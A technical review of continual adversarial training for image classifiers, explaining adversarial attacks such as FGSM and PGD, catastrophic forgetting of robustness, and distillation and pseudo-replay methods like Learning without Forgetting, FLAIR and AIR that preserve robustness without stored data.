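# Continual adversarial training without stored data: can distillation from the old model match replay?

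## Why robustness is lost when a model keeps learning

Continual adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, and keeps training it as new kinds of alteration or new classes of image appear. It combines two older fields, adversarial training and continual learning, which aims to develop methods for teaching a network new tasks without erasing the old ones. This is hard because a network trained only on new material tends to lose the resistance it already had. One remedy is to keep old samples and train on them again. Another is to keep only a frozen copy of the old model and penalise the new model when its outputs drift from the copy's. It is still an open question whether the second remedy protects as well as the first.

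### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the weakness by the way small effects add up. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. If every change has the same sign as the corresponding weight, the model's response shifts by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands of them. Their claim was that deep networks are linear enough to suffer in the same way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack built on this idea made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence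 of 97.6%. (The limit there was a generous one, a quarter of the full pixel range.)

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, attacks are commonly limited to a change of 8/255 per pixel. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts only the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall length of the change, taken as a vector, so the attacker can change a few values a lot if the rest change little.

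Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x and y for an image and its label drawn from the data 𝒟, δ for the change to the image, and 𝒮 for the set of changes within the limit. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong, and W is the largest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that causes this largest loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep it small on average over the data. In practice, each training step computes new attacks on a batch of images using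 the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. An adversarial example is therefore specific to the weights used to compute it, which matters for any method that stores adversarial examples.

Two attacks recur throughout this literature, and they differ in how thoroughly they search for that inner maximum. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, works out in which direction each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss, and moves all of them by the full limit in one step:

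$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the directions each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

After each step, Π moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. Training on CIFAR-10 typically uses ten steps of size 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.

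PGD's extra steps make it a much stronger attack than FGSM. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which they trained against PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with the same perturbation limit. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a particular attack, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

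A defender can make a model look more robust than it is by choosing a convenient attack. AutoAttack has become the standard test for avoiding this. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. Croce and Hein found that individual attacks failed dramatically on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes as covering more than 120 defence models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack. Defenders mostly train on PGD and use AutoAttack only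 for the final evaluation.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The old and new tasks share the same weights, and the loss on the new data does not penalize mistakes on the old. According to *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the damage is so great because updates for the new task tend to line up with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. These updates raise that loss much more than updates in other directions would.

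Freezing the network would prevent the damage, but a frozen network cannot learn. Researchers call this tension between keeping old knowledge (stability) and learning new things (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) notes that some methods for ordinary image classification freeze the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a summary before classification. These methods retain old classes well but struggle when the first task was too small to teach the extractor much.

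Adversarial training worsens the conflict between learning new classes and preserving what the network learned about old ones. *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) describes how this happens. An attack on an image of a new class often works by raising the network's score for an old class. To classify the attacked image correctly, the network has to lower that score, and it has to do so repeatedly because every batch contains such images. A penalty for departing from the old model's outputs pushes the same scores back up.

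Zhou and Hua (2024) report a clear case of forgotten robustness in *Defense without Forgetting*. They trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against PGD, then continued with plain adversarial training against FGSM, without any measures to preserve what the network had learned. Both attacks were limited to perturbations of 8/255. Afterward, the network classified 17.14% of the test images correctly under PGD, compared with 42.56% for a network trained on both attacks together. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%, so little of the robustness from the first stage remained. Under FGSM, the network that had just trained on that attack did better than the jointly trained one, with 60.24% correct compared with 49.81%.

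However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on FGSM with large perturbation limits overfit to the narrow range of examples it produces and have no robustness to PGD. Some of the collapse that Zhou and Hua measured may therefore come from training on FGSM in the second stage rather than from forgetting the first.

Networks also lose robustness when they are trained on attacks other than FGSM. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the data) on StAdv alone, an attack that distorts the image spatially. The network's accuracy under an ℓ2-limited attack fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. Unlike the comparison with joint training, this 24-point drop measures forgetting directly, because both figures come from the same network, before and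 after fine-tuning. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) reports the same kind of loss in a vision transformer, a quite different architecture, trained on three attacks in turn. The loss is well established, though its size seems to vary with the attacks and their order.

### What is missing in an attack sequence and in a class sequence

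Experiments on this problem come in two kinds, and they withhold different things from the defender.

In an attack sequence, the images and classes stay the same while new kinds of attack arrive in turn. Dai and colleagues motivate this setting with an organisation that deploys a model resistant to the known attacks. When a research group publishes a new attack, the organisation has to patch the model without losing resistance to the earlier ones. The defender still has the clean images, which it needs to make the new adversarial examples, but may not have the old attack or the examples it produced.

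The procedure for the old attack is more useful to have than stored examples of it, because a defender can rerun the procedure on the same images against the current network. Stored examples were computed against an earlier state of the network and may have become less effective. Results from Mądry and colleagues give an idea of the size of the effect. Seven-step PGD cut their network's accuracy to 50.0% when computed on that network, but only to 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy. An earlier state of the same network is presumably more similar to it than a separate copy is, so the loss of effectiveness should be smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

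In a class sequence, each task brings new classes with new images, while the attack usually stays the same. Cho and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, into ten tasks of ten, and trained with ten-step PGD throughout. After the last task, the network has to choose among the classes from all the tasks. The old images, both clean and attacked, are no longer available unless the experiment allows a small buffer of saved ones (2,000 images in Cho and colleagues' second set of experiments). Without old images, the attack's code can't be used to generate new adversarial examples of the old classes.

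When a model is trained on a sequence of attacks, the defender can distill from the frozen old model using real images of every class it knows. But when the sequence consists of new classes and there is no buffer, the only real images are of classes the old model has never seen, and its outputs on them reflect what it knew about the earlier classes indirectly at best. Successful distillation across attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will work across classes.

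### The remedies, and the reasons given for storing nothing

Replay means training again on stored old samples or, in an attack sequence, on freshly generated old attacks. Output distillation adds a penalty for the distance between the new model's outputs and those of the frozen old model. The outputs in question may be probabilities or logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Pseudo-replay is output distillation on inputs made to stand in for old data. Zhou and Hua make theirs by adding noise to the new adversarial examples and by blending pairs of them. Honda alters images of new classes until the old model's features for them resemble those of an old class, borrowing the machinery of adversarial attack for the purpose. (Honda's subject is ordinary forgetting, and the resulting networks are not meant to be robust.)

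A method is memory-free if it stores no old samples, but the defender may still keep the old model, and some methods keep more than that. Honda's method keeps an average feature vector for each old class and a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around that average. In Honda's network, a full matrix takes up as much room as 512 of the averages, so the paper includes a way to compress it.

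Joint training means training on all attacks or all classes at once, and researchers usually treat it as the upper bound for a continual method. With several attacks, the trainer can average the loss over them, use the worst attack for each image, or pick one at random for each batch. A network can still exceed this bound on one attack by losing robustness to another. In Zhou and Hua's example, the network that had moved on to FGSM beat the jointly trained one under FGSM by more than ten points, but it had lost most of its resistance to PGD. A method that beats joint training on one attack may only have made the same trade.

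Privacy is the most common reason for storing nothing. Honda cites privacy and limited storage, and Wang and colleagues object to replay on both grounds. Zhou and Hua add that whoever adapts a pre-trained model may have no legal right to the data it was trained on. They also argue that if every new attack means training on all the earlier ones again, the amount of training per update grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Dai and colleagues raise the related concern that a model that is slow to retrain stays vulnerable to the new attack in the meantime.

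### How researchers measure what is kept

Robust accuracy measures performance against one attack at a time, but an attacker can choose among several. A defender who faces a sequence of attacks therefore also needs union accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. The network that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on StAdv scored 45.45% under the ℓ2 attack and 54.5% under StAdv, with a union accuracy of 41.05%. Of the images it classified correctly under the ℓ2 attack, it also classified most correctly under StAdv. With the same separate scores, union accuracy could have been close to zero if the two attacks had succeeded on different images.

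Neither figure separates forgetting from a failure to learn in the first place. Robust backward transfer tries to. It is the average change in robust accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of training. Cho and colleagues define it, for T tasks, as

$$\text{R-BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(RA_{T,t} - RA_{t,t}\right)$$

where RA with subscripts i and j is the accuracy under PGD on task j after the model has learned task i. Negative values mean forgetting.

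Suppose a model learns three tasks in sequence. Its robust accuracy on the first task is 60% right after learning it and 30% after learning all three, a change of −30 points. On the second task, it falls from 55% to 45%, a change of −10 points. The third task is excluded because the model has had no time to forget it. Robust backward transfer is the average of the two changes, (−30 − 10)/2 = −20 points.

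A model that reached only 10% robust accuracy on each task and stayed there would have a forgetting score of zero, so the score should be reported with robust accuracy. Cho and colleagues compute forgetting from PGD accuracy, so a model can show little forgetting and still fail under AutoAttack.

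## Distillation from the old model on new data

A method that stores no data has to distill on the images currently available. When classes arrive in sequence, these images show only classes the old model has never seen. The basic procedure comes from ordinary image classification. Adversarial training complicates it because every image has a clean and an attacked version, and because the attacks make the classification loss conflict with the distillation penalty.

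### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, studied how to train a network on a new task when its original training images are no longer available. The network has layers shared by all tasks and a separate output layer for each task. For example, a network trained on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, might now have to learn bird species. The procedure has three steps.

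1. Freeze the old network, run every bird photograph through it, and record the probabilities it gives to the scene classes.
2. Attach an output layer for the bird species and train that layer alone until it stops improving.
3. Train all the weights together on the bird photographs. One loss compares the predicted species with the correct label. Another compares the network's current scene probabilities with the recorded ones.

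The total loss, apart from a standard penalty on large weights, is

$$L = L_{\text{new}}(y_n, \hat{y}_n) + \lambda\, L_{\text{old}}(y_o, \hat{y}_o)$$

where yₙ is the correct species, yₒ the recorded scene probabilities, and the hats mark the current network's outputs. A larger λ favours the old task. Li and Hoiem set it to 1 in most experiments.

The usual measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

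$$KL(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose there are only three scene classes: forest, garden and beach. The old network gives a photograph of a sparrow the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). After some training on birds, the network gives it (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Then

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.39 - 0.18 + 0 = 0.21$$

The penalty would be zero if the outputs agreed. It is not symmetric, and putting the new output first gives 0.23 for the same pair. Li and Hoiem used the cross-entropy, which exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the old output, so training with either changes the weights in the same direction. They first flattened both sets of probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). Flattening gives more weight to the small probabilities,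 which carry information about which classes resemble each other. Other reasonable measures of disagreement did nearly as well in their tests.

In the real version of this example, the network lost 3.8 points of accuracy on scenes after learning the birds, compared with 8.4 points under ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 under joint training. The method's gap to joint training depended heavily on the new images. Li and Hoiem also started from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs of objects. After the network learned PASCAL VOC, whose object classes overlap with ImageNet's, its ImageNet accuracy was 56.2%, against 56.9% for joint training. The figures were 49.8% and 57.0% when the new task was MNIST, whose handwritten digits are poor images for checking whether a network still treats photographs as it used to.

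These figures come from AlexNet, an early and fairly small network. When the new task was classifying birds, joint training beat distillation on ImageNet by 0.6 points with AlexNet and by 8.0 points with the larger VGG network. Some of the near-parity may therefore be because a small network had less accuracy to lose.

Li and Hoiem scored each task through its own output layer, so their network never had to choose between classes from different tasks, such as a forest and a sparrow. In a class sequence, the network has to choose among all the classes at once, which is harder and affects how the losses interact.

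### An early use for robustness

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation, used as a defence, at first seemed to blunt gradient-based attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that defeated it. Later work treated adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way to transfer it. On that view, distillation from the old model can help only if that model is already robust.

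Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, seem to have been the first to use Learning without Forgetting to transfer robustness. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on only clean CIFAR-10 images. Their penalty, strictly a form of feature distillation, was the ℓ2 distance between the new network's features (the activations just before the output layer) and those of the frozen robust network. They chose to match features because they had found that retraining only the last layers of a robust network on clean images left its robustness intact, while retraining more of the network made it drop suddenly.

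The results on CIFAR-10 depended on the weight of the penalty:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| Penalty weight 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| Penalty weight 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
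| Robust features frozen, output layer retrained | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Non-robust features frozen, output layer retrained | 83.05% | 0.00% |

The robustness vanished when the penalty was close to zero. At a weight of 0.005, the network was as robust as one with frozen features and seven points more accurate on clean images. Its robustness was still far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design reached through adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself.

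These results are from the year before AutoAttack appeared, and a stronger test would probably lower them. They also measure how much robustness transferred to the new classes, not whether the network could still recognise attacked images from CIFAR-100, which is the concern for a defender whose network learns classes in sequence.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an attack sequence. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images, so the old network had already been trained on every class. At a penalty weight of 0.0001, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38% and accuracy under PGD rose from 22.76% to 23.95%. Distillation on clean images alone was therefore enough to preserve the network's limited robustness when the classes stayed the same.

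Carrying robustness to new classes has remained difficult beyond these particular attacks. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) tested the approach on image corruptions such as blur and noise, moving from CIFAR-10 to the more varied CIFAR-100. They measured how much each method closed the gap between an unaided network and one trained directly on corrupted images. Learning without Forgetting closed 16.2% of the gap. Their own method closed 32.6% by matching which images the old network treats as similar, rather than the features themselves. Corruptions are not chosen by an adversary, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks.

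### Whether each model sees the clean or the attacked image

In ordinary distillation, both models receive the same image. In adversarial training, each image also has an attacked version, so the designer must choose which version each model receives. Researchers had already explored the options in adversarial distillation, where a large robust network (the teacher) trains a smaller one (the student). Cho and colleagues adapted three of these methods to class sequences by using the old model as the teacher, and added the prefix "I-" (for incremental) to their names. They also adapted Learning without Forgetting and called their version R-LwF.

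All four methods use the usual classification loss on attacked images of the new classes and differ only in the penalty they add. Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image, fₜ is the new model and fₜ₋₁ is the frozen old model. The subscript "old" restricts the new model's outputs to the old classes.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{R-LwF:}\quad & \alpha\,KL\big([f_t(x)]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x)\big)\\
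\text{I-ARD:}\quad & \beta\,KL\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x)\big)\\
\text{I-RSLAD:}\quad & \beta\big(\alpha\,KL([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x)) + (1-\alpha)\,KL([f_t(x)]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x))\big)\\
\text{I-AdaAD:}\quad & \beta\big(\alpha\,KL([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x')) + (1-\alpha)\,KL([f_t(x)]_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

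R-LwF compares the old and new models only on clean images, so the new model could match the old one on every clean image and still produce quite different outputs under attack.

I-ARD comes from *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019). It trains the new model to match, on an attacked image, the old model's output for the clean image. This preserves the old model's behavior and trains resistance to the attack at the same time. The method can help even when the student is no smaller than the teacher. When an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was distilled into another ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. This result is encouraging for continual training, where the old and new models usually share an architecture, although the student in the paper trained on images of every class.

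I-RSLAD adds a comparison on clean images. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original method, in which the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities and not from the true labels. That isn't possible when classes arrive in sequence, because the old model has no output for the new classes, so Cho and colleagues put the labels back. In the settings they list, α and β both equal 1, which removes the clean comparison and leaves I-RSLAD with the same penalty as I-ARD. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the extra term helps.

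I-AdaAD gives both models the same attacked image and trains the new model to copy the old model's response, whether or not that response is correct. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original AdaAD, which also uses the teacher to search for the attack. Cho and colleagues mention only ordinary ten-step PGD in their training details.

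What the defender has to keep depends on whether the old model is given clean or attacked images. If it is given only clean images, the defender can record its outputs once, as Li and Hoiem did, and discard the model. Random cropping or flipping of the training images makes this harder, and Shafahi and colleagues, who stored their features in advance, trained without it. I-AdaAD needs the old model throughout training because it uses attacked images, which change at every step as the new model changes.

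All these methods depend on the teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that the performance of existing adversarial distillation methods varies significantly from one teacher to another. Someone compressing a network can try several teachers and keep the best, but in continual training the teacher has to be the model from the last update. By the fifth task, that model has already been through several rounds of distillation.

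Clean and attacked images are the main options for distillation inputs. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, an image changed within the same limit as the attacked one so that the teacher's loss is no higher than on the clean image. Computing that loss requires a label the teacher knows, so the method would fit a sequence of new attacks more easily than a sequence of new classes.

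### Separating the old logits from the new

None of these four penalties resolves the conflict over old-class logits, which the classification loss pushes down and distillation holds up. Suppose the old classes are cat and dog, the new ones are ship and truck, and the network is given an attacked image of a ship. The table uses invented numbers to show the network's logits and the push on each, meaning the direction and strength of the change from one training step.

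| | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Ship (new) | Truck (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for the attacked ship | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Push from a loss over all four classes | −0.70 | −0.03 | +0.74 | −0.01 |
| Push from separate losses on the new classes | 0 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.27 |

The network misclassifies the ship as a cat. The ordinary classification loss, shown in the second row of numbers, corrects this by raising the ship logit and lowering the cat logit.

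Suppose the old model also gives this image logits of 3.0 for cat and 0.0 for dog. Among the old classes alone, those correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If training lowers the cat logit to 1.0 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the KL divergence from the old output rises from zero to 0.17. The distillation penalty then pushes the cat logit up with a strength of 0.22, while the classification loss still pushes it down with a strength of 0.24. Because the two nearly cancel, further training on this image barely changes the cat logit, which stays well below the old model's value.

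A KL penalty computed over the old classes alone also doesn't stop training from lowering all their logits by the same amount. If the cat and dog logits fall to 1.0 and −2.0, for example, their probabilities relative to each other stay at 0.95 and 0.05, so the penalty is zero, but the network now predicts ship. The old logits can keep falling this way until the network hardly ever predicts an old class.

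Cho and colleagues' own method, FLAIR (flatness-preserving adversarial incremental learning for robustness), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, removes the conflict by separating the logits. Its classification loss covers only the new classes, and distillation alone governs the old ones:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = BCE\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{new}},\, y\big) + \alpha\, BCE\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}},\, f_{t-1}(x')\big)$$

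Binary cross-entropy (BCE) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it turns each logit into a probability independently of the others. In the example, the classification part no longer pushes on the cat and dog logits, as the last row of the table shows. BCE also closes the loophole, because it compares the logit for each old class with the old model's value for that class. Lowering cat from 3.0 to 1.0 changes its probability from 0.95 to 0.73 whatever happens to dog.

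Cho and colleagues took the separation from earlier work on ordinary class sequences. Li and Hoiem's earlier method also had it in effect, since each task had its own output layer. For distillation, Cho and colleagues chose the AdaAD arrangement, in which both models receive the attacked image, because it worked best in their experiments.

However, separated losses never directly compare a new class with an old one. In the example, the cat logit stays at 3.0, so the ship logit has to rise above 3.0 before the network classifies the image correctly. The push on the ship logit falls from 0.12 when that logit is 2.0 to 0.05 when it reaches 3.0. A loss over all four classes would keep pushing as long as the cat logit was higher. FLAIR protects the old classes partly by giving up that push, so some attacked images of new classes may stay misclassified. The shared layers are another limit, since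 a change that raises the ship logit can still disturb the cat logit through the features both depend on.

### Preserving the old model's response to an attack

FLAIR's other idea concerns the flatness of a robust network's loss landscape, which means that small changes to an input barely alter the loss. Cho and colleagues checked whether this flatness survives further training. For test images of each earlier task, they measured the network's gradient with respect to the input and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, both just after the network had learned the task and at the end of the sequence. The gradient and Hessian had changed considerably under every baseline.

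Penalising these changes directly would be expensive, because a Hessian for a 3,072-value image has over nine million entries for every output. The Taylor expansion offers a cheaper way. Let δ be the attack, so that x′ = x + δ. For a small δ,

$$f_t(x+\delta) \approx f_t(x) + \nabla f_t(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_t(x)\,\delta$$

where ∇fₜ is the gradient and Hₜ the Hessian. Subtracting the clean output leaves only the terms that describe how the output responds to the attack:

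$$\Delta f_t = f_t(x+\delta) - f_t(x) \approx \nabla f_t(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_t(x)\,\delta$$

The same holds for the old model. Flatness-preserving distillation therefore penalises the distance D between the two differences:

$$L_{\text{FPD}} = D\big(\Delta f_t,\, \Delta f_{t-1}\big)$$

Suppose an attack raises the old model's cat logit from 1.0 to 1.4 and the new model's from 0.2 to 2.2. The responses are 0.4 and 2.0, so the new model is much more sensitive and is penalized. A new model whose logit rose from 2.0 to 2.4 would not be penalized, even though both its outputs are 1.0 higher than the old model's, because the penalty depends only on the responses. Cho and colleagues give the KL divergence as an example of D. Using it would require first converting the responses to probabilities, since they can be negative.

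The derivation drops higher-order terms, assuming δ is small. This assumption is more plausible for one pixel than for the whole image, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. The approximation error doesn't affect training, because the loss uses the actual outputs. The expansion is used only to interpret what the penalty preserves.

Each comparison covers only the direction of the current attack, so a gradient could change a great deal in other directions without affecting the comparison. This may matter less for robust networks. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) uses the same connection in reverse, arguing that robust networks are close to linear around each image, so a student that matches the teacher's gradients will also match its outputs at nearby points.

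Copying the old model's responses on images of ships seems to preserve some flatness around images of cats, though it is less obvious that it should. In Cho and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, adding the penalty cut the average gradient change on earlier tasks' test images from 0.964 to 0.582.

The full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{FLAIR}} ={}& BCE\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{new}},\, y\big) + \alpha\, BCE\big([f_t(x')]_{\text{old}},\, f_{t-1}(x')\big)\\
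&+ \beta\, D\big(\Delta f_t,\, \Delta f_{t-1}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

with α = 0.5 and β = 2. The first task uses only the classification part, since there is no old model yet. For each later task, training starts from a copy of the old model. At every step it computes PGD attacks against the current new model, runs the clean and attacked images through both models, and updates only the new one. The same loss works with a buffer, whose images simply join the new ones. A variant called FLAIR+ adds stronger random augmentation of the training images, because each task supplies few images and adversarial training needs many.

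FLAIR's two distillation terms overlap, even though they are derived separately. If the new model matches the old one's outputs on an attacked image and also the change in outputs that the attack causes, it must match the clean outputs too. I-AdaAD with both terms on also compares the models on clean and attacked images, but its KL penalties would let all the old-class logits fall by the same amount, which FLAIR's binary cross-entropy prevents. FLAIR's classification loss also doesn't work against the distillation, unlike I-AdaAD's. Even so, without stored data, FLAIR classified only about 17% of images correctly under AutoAttack after the five CIFAR-10 tasks.

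### Regularising without an old model

Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which Dai and colleagues propose for attack sequences, also looks at the difference between attacked and clean outputs, but it involves only one model:

$$R_{\text{ALR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\big\lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\big\rVert_2$$

Here h gives the model's logits, m is the number of training images, and C(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of image xᵢ that the attack allows. If the clean logits are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the worst attack changes them to (1.4, 1.3, −1.0), they have moved by (−0.6, 0.8, 0), a distance of 1.0. Training adds this distance, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the ordinary adversarial loss. Finding the worst attack requires a separate optimisation, which Dai and colleagues cut to a single step to save time.

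The form resembles that of TRADES, an established adversarial training method that uses the KL divergence between predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Dai and colleagues instead use the Euclidean distance between logits, and apply it when they first train the model and whenever they fine-tune it on a new attack. They justify this theoretically with a bound that relates the gap in loss between two attacks to how far each attack can move the logits.

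FLAIR's flatness penalty pulls the new model's response towards the old model's, while ALR pulls it towards zero. If the old model was sensitive to some attack, FLAIR penalises the new model for becoming less sensitive, whereas ALR encourages it to. But ALR carries no information about what the old model learned. A network that gave every image the same logits would have an ALR penalty of zero and be useless as a classifier. In an attack sequence, the classification loss prevents this because the defender still has labelled images of every class. In a class sequence without stored images, nothing in ALR would keep the network from forgetting earlier classes.

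## Pseudo-replay: substitutes for the old data

Distillation on new images compares the old and new models only on those images. Pseudo-replay adds inputs that stand in for the old data, so that the comparison covers more of what the old model learned. The idea predates deep learning. Robins (1995), in *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*, gave a small trained network inputs made of random zeros and ones, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into the training on new items. The outputs only had to show how the network behaved before the new training, so they did not need to be correct. The network forgot much less when it was trained to keep reproducing them.

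This trick would work perfectly for a linear model with n inputs and no constant term, because the model's outputs on any n linearly independent inputs determine it completely. So n random inputs would preserve its behaviour as well as the old data would. Deep networks have no such guarantee. A random image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph looks like television static, and the old network's outputs on static reveal little about how it classifies cats. Preserving robustness is harder still, because the substitutes have to preserve how the network responds to attacks on the old images as well as to the images themselves.

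Later methods therefore use substitutes that are closer to the old data. Most alter new images, generate images from the old model, or sample features from stored statistics. A few experiments use condensed datasets, which are small synthetic training sets made from the old images before they are deleted, or unlabelled images from other sources.

### Altered copies of the new data

AIR (Anisotropic & Isotropic Replay), which Zhou and Hua presented at CVPR in 2024, is designed to defend a model against a sequence of attacks. The defender still has images of every class, and an adversarial image of a cat looks like a cat whichever attack produced it. Zhou and Hua therefore argue that altered copies of the current adversarial examples can replace the old ones, without a large memory.

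Distilling on the current examples unaltered would conflict with the classification loss. Suppose the old model gives an attacked image of a dog a probability of 0.3 for dog and 0.6 for cat. The classification loss pulls the new model towards dog, while distillation on the same image pulls it towards cat. AIR reduces this conflict by making separate images for distillation.

Isotropic replay produces a noisy copy of each attacked image x′:

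$$x_{\text{IR}} = \mathcal{T}(x' + \lambda r)$$

where r is Gaussian noise, λ sets its strength, and 𝒯 randomly rotates, crops, flips and erases parts of the image. These changes partly break up the attack's pattern but leave the subject recognisable. Anisotropic replay blends the attacked image with another one, x′ₛ, from the same batch:

$$x_{\text{AR}} = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\, x'_s, \qquad \alpha \sim U[0.3,\, 0.7]$$

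The limits on α ensure that both images contribute substantially to the blend. Zhou and Hua hope that blends will also prepare the network for unfamiliar images, so that a mix of a lion and a tiger, for example, might prepare it for a liger.

The frozen old model labels both kinds of substitute, and the new model has to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}} = KL\big(f_t(x_{\text{IR}})\,\Vert\,f_{t-1}(x_{\text{IR}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = KL\big(f_{t-1}(x_{\text{AR}})\,\Vert\,f_t(x_{\text{AR}})\big)$$

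(Zhou and Hua put the new model first in one penalty and the old model first in the other, without saying why.)

Mixup, the standard training technique that AIR adapts, blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Zhou and Hua tried the equivalent, using a blend of the old model's outputs for the two images as the label, but training sometimes collapsed. They suggest that the old model's outputs are already inaccurate, that mixing them accumulates the errors, and that the network's nonlinearity may make this worse.

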